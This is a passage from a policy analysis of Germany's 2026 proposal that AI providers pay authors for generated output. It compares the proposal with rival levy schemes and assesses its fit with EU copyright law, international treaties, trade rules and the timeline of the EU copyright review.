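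| Open Future's levy | Commercial supply of a model trained on public content | Only by restricting access to the work | Rights holders and stewards of public content | That the model learned from public content | Yes |
| Mistral's levy | Commercial supply of a model in Europe | Not for pre-training on the open web | A fund for new content and culture | The provider's revenue | Yes |
| Creative Commons' fund | Commercial use of an AI system | Yes, by opting out | Shared information resources | Probably only the provider's revenue | Yes, if it covers every system sold in the EU |
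| No new payment | Voluntary contracts only | Yes, by opting out | Whoever signs | Copying in the EU | No |

### Where they really part

All four payment schemes base the duty to pay on something that happens in Europe after training, so they would apply to a model from California in largely the same way. They differ in what the money is for, and a comparison of two hypothetical developers shows how much that difference matters.

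The German scheme would charge the developer that trains only on nineteenth-century novels if its crime stories compete with Clara's. Open Future's proposal would apparently charge it too if the developer found the novels online, because they are publicly available, and part of the money would go to libraries like those that digitised them. The developer that trains on the whole web but sells its model only for detecting insurance fraud would probably owe nothing under the German scheme, but it would have to pay under the Open Future, Mistral and Creative Commons proposals.

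A government that mainly worries about authors losing their income should prefer the German result in both cases. One that thinks AI companies owe something for what they took from the web should prefer a levy on models, since the fraud detector was trained on Clara's website just as a chatbot was.

The dispute about refusal is harder to settle, because evidence about prices can resolve only part of it. Open Future can show that few small authors will ever sell a licence, and conclude that they lose little by giving up the right to refuse. That argument will not persuade an author who wants to keep a memoir out of a model for personal reasons. For her, the German scheme is better than Open Future's if the memoir is freely available online, and opt-in is better still, because she would not have to do anything to protect it.

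The German proposal is also the only one of these that makes each author's payment depend on whether they have opted out, although Senftleben's model does something similar. Open Future's scheme and the two funds could divide their money without a record of who has opted out.

The same feature makes the German scheme a poor bargain for AI companies. Mistral is willing to pay because it expects access to the open web and protection from lawsuits. Under the German proposal, a provider would pay for its output and still have to respect every opt-out, negotiate with the owners of large catalogues and prove its compliance. It might gain access to more works over time if the payment persuaded authors like Jonas to withdraw their opt-outs. But the published accounts mention no protection from liability, so even a developer that accepts the principle of a levy has good reason to prefer Mistral's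 proposal.

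## Would a payment on outputs fit copyright law, EU law and trade rules?

The German government wants AI providers to pay for the stories and songs their systems generate, even if these copy nothing protected by copyright. EU law doesn't clearly forbid such a payment. Its chances in court would depend on its legal form, and the German scheme has features suited to different forms.

### Charging for what copyright leaves free

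Under both the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement and the WIPO Copyright Treaty, copyright doesn't cover ideas. If the first author of a mystery set on a North Sea island could charge for the idea, everyone who later wrote such a mystery would have to pay. In Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*, Senftleben argues that ideas, concepts and styles must stay free because new works grow out of them. The provider of a chatbot that writes an original island mystery can therefore object that it has used only ideas, which are free for everyone to use.

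One answer, from the legal scholar Karl Riesenhuber, whom Staats cites, is that such output is a "collective reproduction" of the works behind it. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's judgment in *Pelham* (2019). The Court held that a musician who samples a recording and alters the sample until no listener can recognise it does not reproduce the recording. A chatbot's island mystery probably resembles any one of Clara's novels even less than such a sample resembles the recording.

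The treaties limit what copyright protects, but they don't stop a legislature from charging companies on other grounds. Novelists would still owe nothing for using an idea, and nobody would need permission to write an island mystery, with or without a chatbot. The objection does defeat the theory that the story infringes Clara's copyright, so the government has to find another basis for the payment.

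### Compensation, a new right or a tax

The payment could compensate authors for an exception to copyright. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive takes away Clara's power to charge for training, and the payment would make up for that, as the device levy does for private copying. This would explain why Germany wants to pay Clara, whose novels fall under the exception, but not Jonas, whose opt-out takes his novels outside it.

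However, a payment that also covers models trained abroad doesn't work as compensation. If a developer copied Clara's novels in Virginia, EU law did not govern the copying, so the developer never relied on Article 4 and there is no European exception to compensate her for. Drexl argues that any payment due when a company distributes an AI system has this problem, because it reaches every provider on the market but no longer compensates for the freedom to use the works.

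The legislature could instead create a new related right. Related rights exist alongside copyright and protect performers, record labels and press publishers, among others. Drexl places his revenue share for authors within copyright, but it works in a similar way, because authors would receive it whether or not a system had used their works. He cites the journalists' share of press publishers' income as a precedent.

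A claim of this kind could cover the model from Virginia. But Jonas loses readers to AI just as Clara does, so it would be harder to explain why he gets nothing. Drexl adds that the EU would have to change the rules for collecting societies, which generally have to pay out according to use. The societies cannot choose another method on their own. Flechsig's *No cultural funding from a collecting society at its own discretion* (2026), a comment on an Advocate General's opinion about VG Wort, also rules out in its title payments to "unauthorised parties".

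A tax or special charge would not have to be linked to anyone's work. Germany has long collected a film levy from cinemas and video companies to support film production. Its Constitutional Court upheld the levy in 2014, partly because these companies benefit from a healthy film industry. Senftleben's argument that AI companies need new human works could support a similar charge on those companies. EU law also lets a member state collect contributions from streaming services based in other member states, calculated on what they earn from its own audience.

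Mistral's fund comes closest to this model, whereas the German scheme would pay individual rights holders. The "claim to remuneration" that Schwarzkopp reports could be either compensation or a new right.

### Does competition count as harm?

If the EU chose compensation, it would have to take account of the Court of Justice's judgment in *Padawan* (2010). Padawan was a Spanish company that sold blank discs and MP3 players, and a collecting society demanded a levy on them. The Court held that fair compensation must correspond to the harm that the private-copying exception causes authors. A country may presume, without proof, that private buyers copy music, but it may not charge the levy on discs that clearly serve other purposes, such as storing a firm's business records.

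The Court kept this link between payment and harm in later judgments. In *ACI Adam* (2014), it held that a levy must not cover copies from unlawful sources, because the exception doesn't cover them. In *Copydan* (2015), it accepted that a country may waive payment if the harm is minimal. In *EGEDA* (2016), it rejected Spain's practice of paying compensation from its general budget, because Spain could not ensure that the people who benefited from private copying bore the cost.

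The presumption in *Padawan* would help Clara, since she wouldn't have to prove that a particular model used her books. But she can lose the fee she might have charged for the training copy, and she may also lose readers to the finished system. The lost fee fits easily within *Padawan*, but it is probably small for a mid-list novelist. Germany wants providers to pay because of the lost readers.

Supporters of the payment can argue that free copying makes the system better at writing crime stories, so the exception causes some of the lost sales. But as in *Kadrey v. Meta*, they would have to show that a developer could not draw away the same readers without free copying.

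Drexl sees a further problem in *Premier League* (2011), where the Court held that appropriate remuneration must be reasonable in relation to the economic value of the service, which depends partly on how many people enjoy it. He concludes that fees on this basis are limited to outputs that reproduce a work, since somebody who reads the chatbot's mystery, for example, is not enjoying Clara's novel.

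Market-wide competition therefore probably doesn't count as harm under the present rules. But *Padawan* interprets a directive, and the EU legislature can set a different standard in a new one. The legislature would still have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to run a business as well as intellectual property. A provider could challenge the charge as disproportionate if the legislature had no reasonable estimate of the harm, and the evidence so far supports such an estimate in only a few markets.

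### The three-step test, with and without payment

The three-step test appears in the Berne Convention, TRIPS and the EU's InfoSoc Directive. If the Court of Justice agrees with Advocate General Szpunar that the current exception passes this test, the test does not require a payment, and the EU could introduce one only as a policy choice.

Senftleben sees no conflict with the second step, because it protects the normal exploitation of "the work", in the singular. A flood of crime stories may hurt crime writers in general, but a story doesn't take over the market for one of Clara's novels unless it copies her expression. Authors don't normally earn money by licensing ideas or styles, because they have never owned them. Senftleben is less sure about the third step, which forbids unreasonable harm to the rights holder's legitimate interests.

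Payment matters only at the third step, where it can offset the harm to authors. Senftleben traces this use of payment to the 1967 Stockholm conference, where states first adopted the test. On his reading, a payment would make the exception more likely to pass.

Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* reads the second step much more strictly. It describes "functional substitution at scale", which has three signs:

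1. The AI output serves the same purpose as human works.
2. Users regard the two as interchangeable.
3. The output displaces human works in a particular market segment, or will foreseeably do so.

On this view, training conflicts with normal exploitation when it leads to this and the outputs do little to transform the originals. Developers then need the authors' permission. Non-commercial research could remain free. Most commercial training would fall between these two cases and require a levy that reflects its measurable effect on the market.

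The two sides agree that payment cannot make an exception lawful if it fails the second step. This is a problem for the German government, which justifies the payment by pointing to outputs that compete with human works. Stronger proof that song generators displace composers would also strengthen the argument that an exception for training them fails the second step. If it does fail, the EU would have to require permission instead of payment.

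Senftleben avoids this problem by considering the competition only at the third step. His reading also fits the words "the work" better. But the only formal ruling on the TRIPS version of the test gives the stricter view some support. In that ruling, from 2000, a WTO panel asked whether an exception enters into economic competition with the ways rights holders normally earn money. The case concerned bars and shops that played existing music, so the panel did not have to decide whether new songs can cause such a conflict.

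### Paid only for staying open

Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, authors must not have to complete a formality to enjoy or exercise their rights. The Wolters Kluwer article on market dilution argues that the EU's opt-out is such a formality, because an author loses her exclusive right over mining unless she places a machine-readable notice on her website. Defenders of the opt-out can reply that the exception limits the right from the start and the notice only narrows the exception, but this distinction makes little practical difference to an author who doesn't know about robots.txt.

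Germany would keep the opt-out. Clara would still lose her exclusive right by doing nothing, but she would receive money for it. That helps only if the payment is automatic. If she had to register her novels as open to training, she would face a formality to get paid as well as one to keep her right. The government could point out that authors already have to sign up with a collecting society to receive their share of the device levy, but they sign that contract once, whereas Clara would have to declare the status of every book.

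The Berne ban protects authors outside a work's country of origin. A French novelist could invoke it against a German registration rule, but Clara could not for books first published in Germany. The EU would be unlikely to design a scheme that treated French novelists better in Germany than German ones.

Equal treatment is a harder problem. In *Seven.One* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Germany could not exclude broadcasters from the compensation for private copying altogether if some of them suffered more than minimal harm. Jonas could similarly argue that AI stories take readers from him as well as from Clara. The government would answer that his position differs because he has kept a right he can sell.

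That answer works if the payment compensates authors for unpaid training on their works, because Jonas has not allowed any. It is weak if the payment is for competition, because his opt-out doesn't protect him from competing with stories by a model trained on other people's books. The government therefore needs the compensation theory to exclude Jonas and the competition theory to charge for a model trained in Virginia. A court might accept the combination as an incentive for authors to keep their works open to training, but the legislature would have to state that purpose and show that the incentive is proportionate.

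Authors also don't always make the choice themselves. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the judgment against Suno, describes supplementary agreements in which composers and music publishers gave GEMA the exclusive right to use their works in AI systems for training, fine-tuning and output. One composer had signed no such agreement, and two co-writers authorised GEMA separately in early 2026, so establishing who could decide took some paperwork even for a handful of songs.

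A pending Belgian case offers a partial solution. Belgium gives authors and performers a right to payment from streaming services, which they cannot waive or transfer and which they keep even after assigning their exclusive rights to a producer. According to the Court of Justice's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar considers that EU law in principle allows a country to separate the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it. But he finds that some of Belgium's detailed rules breach EU law, particularly the freedom to provide services.

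A similar claim would stop Clara's publisher from taking her share of the AI payments by contract, but the publisher could still opt out, and under the German scheme she would then lose that share. To protect her, the law would have to require her consent for an opt-out or let her keep her share when the publisher opts out without it.

Szpunar also insists that rights holders must remain able to authorise the use of their works for free. A photographer who wants anyone to be able to use her pictures without charge might object to a compulsory AI payment made partly on her behalf. She could decline her share, but if the provider owed a fixed percentage of its revenue, it would still pay the same amount. The tariff could take such works into account. The problem is more serious under Open Future's scheme, because nobody could waive the claim.

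### Must American authors be paid too?

Under the Berne Convention, a country must give foreign authors the rights it gives its own, including rights it creates later. This principle, called national treatment, applies even though the United States has no payment on AI output that could benefit Clara in return.

The Court of Justice ruled in *RAAP* (2020) that only the EU legislature could restrict performers' right to a share of the fee that radio stations and bars pay for playing recordings, and only in clear terms. The EU directive gave performers this right regardless of nationality, but Irish law excluded many from outside Europe, so the record label could keep the whole fee. The Court rejected Ireland's argument that it could respond in kind to the United States, which had limited its own obligations on such fees under an international treaty. In *Kwantum* (2024), a dispute over a chair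 by the American designers Charles and Ray Eames, the Court took a similar view of copyright in applied art.

If a new EU law promised payment to "authors", American authors would therefore qualify. The legislature could exclude foreign rightholders only where international treaties allow it. The Berne Convention leaves very little room to exclude authors if the payment is a copyright claim. The treaties leave more room for exclusions from related rights, because they require national treatment for performers and record labels mainly for the rights they list. The EU might thus have to grant the payment to an American songwriter but not to her record label.

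An entirely new right could be even narrower. The EU already limits its separate database right to European makers, and its press publishers' right to publishers based in the EU. But if the EU used a new right to pay novelists because AI competes with their novels, American novelists could argue that the right was copyright under another name.

Treating American authors equally would reduce payments to Europeans. In the earlier invented example, the average rights holder received €68 a year from one provider. If those rights holders were all European, and American authors became entitled to 40% of the money, the Europeans would get about €41 each on average. The real American share could be higher in film and pop music and lower in German crime fiction.

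The German condition would limit this outflow, because an American film studio or record label that opts out to sell licences would, like Jonas, lose its share. An American novelist who has never opted out would keep hers if a collecting society could find her.

### Who could pass the law?

The EU would probably rely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. Such a law would need the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, meaning at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU would have to show that differing national rules hinder trade between member states or are likely to. That should be possible if several countries were preparing their own AI payments.

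Article 114 excludes taxes, and EU tax laws normally require every government to agree. If the payment counted as a tax, a single country that hosts the European headquarters of large technology companies could block it. Supporters therefore have a strong reason to design it as a copyright claim and to keep the money out of public budgets.

Senftleben thinks that national legislatures, including Germany's, are free to regulate AI output because the EU has not done so. The Belgian case partly supports this view but shows that a national scheme can fail on its details. Calling the payment copyright would also help Germany act alone. EU law generally prevents a member state from imposing its own rules on online services based in another member state, but it makes an exception for copyright and related rights.

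### A trade dispute with the United States

A charge that applies equally to European and foreign providers doesn't openly discriminate, but the United States could still complain at the WTO that the burden falls mostly on American companies. Such a case would take years, and the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so unilateral US tariffs are the more immediate danger.

In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that shift significant funds from American companies to foreign governments or the domestic businesses they favour. It criticised countries that make American streaming services finance local productions. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees,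 which large online services would have paid to telecoms companies. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among the possible targets.

None of these statements was about payments for AI output. Still, a levy on revenue to finance European culture would closely resemble the streaming-service contributions criticised in the memorandum. A copyright claim would be easier to defend, since the money would go to private rights holders and the French company Mistral would also have to pay. But Senftleben has remarked that a payment could offset the cost advantage of AI content, and an American official could quote this as evidence of protectionism.

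Excluding American authors would leave more money for Europeans, but it would make the scheme look much more like the transfer that the memorandum describes. If the EU included them, it could reply that American authors benefit too, though these would mostly be individuals like Clara. The American music companies and film studios with the most influence in Washington would probably opt out to sell licences, so they would get no share and have little reason to defend the scheme.

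## Where does the EU copyright review stand, and who supports what?

Germany submitted its proposal to the EU's review of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which requires the Commission to examine how its rules have worked, but no earlier than June 2026. The Commission is also preparing a separate new copyright law, which would most likely be where a payment for AI-generated content is added. By early December, the Commission had held two rounds of consultation but had not published a draft.

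### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament took a position before the Commission had asked for evidence. It adopted a resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (Lacourt, 2026). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, led the work on the resolution, as he had on the 2019 directive.

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for far more disclosure than the AI Act requires. Providers would have to list each protected work they have used, for live retrieval as well as for training. If a provider didn't fully comply, courts would presume that it had used the work in dispute unless it proved otherwise. A provider that lost such a case would also have to pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs.

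GEMA has proposed a similar presumption, but under Parliament's version Jonas could look for his novels on the list. If they were missing, he might have to show that the list was incomplete before a court would apply the presumption, so he could still face part of the original problem of proof.

Members also want EU copyright law to apply to every model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it, and they would bar models that don't comply. Germany's demand for proof of compliance has the same aim. Members favour voluntary licensing agreements, including collective ones for whole sectors, and insist that rights holders stay free to refuse a licence and to set their price.

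The European Parliament's position on flat rates is awkward for the German government. Members oppose any framework that gives AI providers a global licence for training in exchange for a flat-rate payment, and they want providers and rightsholders to negotiate what works are worth. Ten days later, Mistral's chief executive published a levy proposal that comes close to the model Parliament had rejected.

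It is less clear whether the objection applies to the German scheme. A collective payment for works that anyone may train on looks a lot like a flat rate, but Jonas could still refuse, and providers would pay for output rather than for a licence. Because the objection appears in a paragraph about paying for past uses, supporters of the German scheme could also argue that the objection doesn't cover a rule for the future.

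Other passages help Germany's case. Members state that generative AI competes directly with creators' work, and they ask the Commission to assess generated content that may replace human expression. They also ask it to propose, where appropriate, ways to make AI providers compensate news outlets when the providers "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue". Much like Germany's proposed payment, this compensation would depend on lost readers rather than copied wording. Members propose nothing comparable for novels or music.

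The resolution has no legal force. Parliament can ask for a law, but only the Commission can propose one. GESAC, the umbrella organisation of Europe's authors' societies, welcomes the "firm position" in favour of creators in *Plenary vote* (2026), where its general manager also calls the text a "political report". The vote still matters because Parliament would have to approve any later law, but some of the 460 members who backed the resolution may hesitate once a bill sets a payment rate.

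In its formal reply, the European Commission mostly promises to explore options, including measures to make licences easier to conclude and to pay rights holders in a way that respects the market value of their works. It will also look into strengthening rights holders' position in enforcement. It does not take up the presumption of use, and offers only to consider other ways of getting information to rights holders.

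On output, the Commission plans to study AI-generated content and technology that can detect and remove infringing material. For the news media, it will evaluate whether current law can limit the "adverse substitutive effects" of techniques such as live retrieval. This is the part of its plans closest to Germany's concern.

### The call for evidence

On 13 May the Commission published a call for evidence on a possible new law, with answers due by 25 June. A parallel survey on experience with the 2019 directive closed on 14 June.

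Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026), a Norwegian page on the planned directive, reproduces the Commission's objective of making Europe's creative sectors more competitive and facilitating innovation. For AI, that means easier licensing between rights holders and providers, and stronger enforcement. Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* also reports that the Commission is seeking better pay for creators and easier access for AI providers.

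The options for AI were still vague. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality*, they are:

- more information about the content that AI companies use
- mediation or arbitration in licensing disputes
- steps towards appropriate remuneration for creators
- measures against AI imitations of performers.

An output payment could fall under the third option, which does not specify a method of payment. The Commission also left open whether it would legislate at all.

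The same law may cover online piracy of live events, payments for foreign sound recordings, and research. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* calls the plan a "legislative Christmas tree". Combining these issues gives governments more to trade in negotiations, but a dispute over football streams could also delay the AI provisions.

The Commission is considering a reciprocity rule for the fee that radio stations and bars pay to play recordings. Performers from outside the EU would get a share only if their own country pays Europeans. If the EU adopts that rule, somebody will probably propose the same one for American record labels' share of AI payments under the German scheme.

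The Blind Spot post makes a more fundamental criticism, that the Commission treats all use of works by AI as one thing, although training differs from inference, which means running a finished model to answer a request. When a chatbot retrieves a newspaper article, both sides can in principle trace which article it used and how often, so they have a basis for negotiation. In training, nobody can put a value on one book among billions of texts. The post therefore argues that mediation is useful for retrieval, but that payment for training will probably look more like a levy.

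Germany's payment doesn't fit neatly under either training or retrieval, because the author's claim would come partly from the training and partly from the competition. The post warns that the categories the Commission chooses now will shape its impact assessment, the study of costs and benefits behind a legislative proposal, and therefore the proposal itself. If the Commission considers only those two categories, it could easily overlook a payment like Germany's.

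In May, the Commission did not expect to reopen the text of the 2019 directive, which gives Germany an advantage over more radical reformers. A new directive could introduce a payment for output without changing Article 4, whereas a general requirement to ask permission before training would contradict it. The obstacle to such a requirement is political rather than legal, since a new directive can amend an old one. The Commission has told Parliament that it is examining the effect of the mining exceptions.

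### The questionnaire

The second consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. According to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, it was open to rights holders, generative AI providers, collecting societies, research bodies and national authorities, among others. The German submission is most likely a response to this round, because the call for evidence had ended in June.

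The European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has three pages on generative AI. The first has a general heading, the second covers licensing and enforcement, and the third covers AI imitations of performers. None of the headings mentions remuneration, transparency or the burden of proof, so they do not show which options the Commission offered on those points, or whether a payment on outputs was one of them.

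The form has free-text fields and a page for additional documents, so respondents could raise points its questions did not cover. Open Future submitted its paper on a collective payment tied to training, and Creative Commons asked for its levy without individual claims. Creative Commons also argues that copyright is the wrong tool for dealing with imitations and that personality rights fit the problem better. Even if the answer lies outside copyright, the question of imitations overlaps with the one Germany raises, because a generated song in a famous singer's voice competes with her about as directly as any output could.

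The consultation closed on the day Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google*. Respondents who met the deadline therefore didn't know that he would find AI training without payment compatible with the three-step test. The Commission will have to take this into account when it reads many of their legal arguments.

### Fifteen culture ministers

While the Commission was going through the answers, Germany got other governments to back a demand for quick action. Wolfram Weimer, Germany's minister of state for culture, led the initiative, and the EU's culture ministers discussed it in Brussels on 20 November.

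Reports disagree on how many countries took part. Euronews' *'Time for action'* (2026) counted 11, including Germany, on 17 November, three days before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Hesse reported 15, including Germany, and links to the German government's press release. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, also counts 15 ministers, but Satellifacts still reported 13 countries on 3 December.

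Fifteen is the best-supported final number of countries, because it comes from the government that organised the initiative and dates from the meeting. The figure of 13 may be an interim count, since no report mentions a country withdrawing. The reports name Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.

The 15 countries ask the Commission to propose, as soon as possible, a law that strengthens copyright in the age of AI. They want authors and other rights holders to be paid appropriately when AI companies use their works. Weimer also asks for better enforcement and more transparency about training data, and he wants AI companies to keep lawful access to protected content.

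Signing the initiative does not commit a government to Germany's proposed payment for AI output. The accounts of the initiative mention no payment model, and dpa reported on the German submission only a week later. A minister who prefers licences, a presumption of use or a levy on models could also have signed.

A qualified majority requires 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The group's 15 countries make up 55.6% of the 27 member states, so it would miss the first threshold if one country dropped out. The six named countries have about 59% of the population, so the other nine would have to add about six percentage points to reach the second.

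But culture ministers are more likely than other ministers to side with authors. Copyright laws usually go to the Council's competitiveness formation, where economics ministers sit, and a country's position can change before a proposal reaches them. The fifteen signatures show that many governments want a law, but not that all 15 would vote for a particular one.

### Do the German ministries agree?

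Two members of the German government are promoting copyright reform in Brussels, but they emphasize different things. Weimer told the press that whoever uses creative work must respect it and pay for it appropriately. Stefanie Hubig, whose justice ministry is responsible for copyright, wants AI providers to pay for the content their systems generate.

These positions are compatible, but they lead to different bills. Weimer describes a charge for using works, which could take the form of training licences. Hubig considers such licences insufficient on their own.

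No public disagreement between the two is known, and the submission states the position of the whole federal government. Its warning that new rules could make foundation models more expensive suggests that officials also considered the interests of companies that buy AI. The economics or digital ministry could have asked for the warning, but nothing published so far shows who did.

### Reactions since 27 November

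No collecting society, authors' organisation, record label, publisher, technology association, AI company or other government is known to have reacted directly to the German submission so far. Some may have commented in newsletters or on social media, and many may be waiting to learn the rate and the definition of competition.

Tobias Holzmüller, GEMA's chief executive, called the ministers' initiative a significant step and thanked Weimer for leading it. GESAC saw it as "a strong signal". Schlinger reported both comments on 23 November, four days before the output payment became news, so neither counts as support for the payment.

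Earlier statements give a rough idea of where the main participants stand.

| Who | Latest known position | On a payment for output |
|---|---|---|
| German government | Submission, reported on 27 November 2026 | For it, with shares only for those who allow free training |
| The 14 other countries in the ministers' group | Joint call for a law, 20 November 2026 | No common position reported |
| European Parliament | Resolution of 10 March 2026 | Proposes none, apart from compensation for news media |
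| European Commission | Consultation closed, no draft yet | Undecided |
| GEMA | Statement to the Bundestag, February 2026 | For it, alongside payment for training |
| Initiative Urheberrecht | Statement to the Bundestag, 2026 | For it, on top of permission for training |
| Open Future | Discussion paper, 10 November 2026 | Prefers a levy on models trained on public content |
| Mistral | Newspaper article, 20 March 2026 | Prefers a revenue levy with protection from liability |
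| CCIA Europe | Position papers, summer 2026 | Against any new payment |

GEMA and Initiative Urheberrecht will probably like the payment and dislike the condition attached to it. The large music companies could keep selling licences as they do now, but they might worry that a big pool of free songs would push down their prices.

Technology companies have reason to object to some opt-out rules as well as to the payment. In September, Wham (2026) urged the Commission to avoid "flawed opt-outs" and support international standards instead, writing in *Copyright & AI* on a website run by the technology association CCIA. Wham may not oppose Germany's wish for simpler and verifiable opt-outs, because an international standard could also provide them. The dispute would begin if the EU prescribed its own opt-out tool before the standards bodies had finished.

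### When could a payment start?

The date of the Commission's proposal has slipped. In May, MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reported a possible proposal in early 2027, and Initiative Urheberrecht expected it in the first quarter. According to Cornelißen, the Commission's work programme now lists the second quarter for a legislative package that also affects copyright.

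The Commission may have to write its copyright review without guidance from the Court of Justice on AI training. The Commission told Parliament that the Court would in due course interpret Article 4 in the *Like Company* case, but Advocate General Szpunar has since advised the judges not to answer the training questions.

After the Commission's proposal, Parliament and the Council, where the governments vote, will each settle a position and then negotiate a common text. The new law is provisionally titled a directive, so every member state would also have to write it into national law. A regulation would be faster because it applies directly, but nothing suggests that the Commission plans one.

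The Commission proposed the 2019 directive in September 2016, and the EU adopted it 31 months later. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to implement it, and some were late, as CMS's *Is the EU's copyright legislation fit for purpose in the AI context?* (2026) notes. At the same pace, a proposal from the second quarter of 2027 would become binding national law in early 2032.

| Assumption | EU adopts the law | Rule applies |
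|---|---|---|
| Agreement within 18 months, one year for national laws | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Agreement shortly before the 2029 European elections, two years for national laws | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| Same pace as the 2019 directive | Around the turn of 2029–30 | Early 2032 |

Negotiators have reason to finish before the European Parliament elections in mid-2029, because new members might reopen settled points. The EU can legislate quickly. The digital omnibus on the AI Act took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it, though it mostly adjusted existing rules and did not create a new claim to payment.

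A start in 2030 or 2031 seems realistic if the Commission includes the German idea in its first draft. If Parliament or the Council has to add it later, the Commission's impact assessment may not include an estimate of its costs, and opponents could demand one before they agree. Clara's first payment would come after the start date, because the collecting societies and the providers would first have to agree on a tariff.
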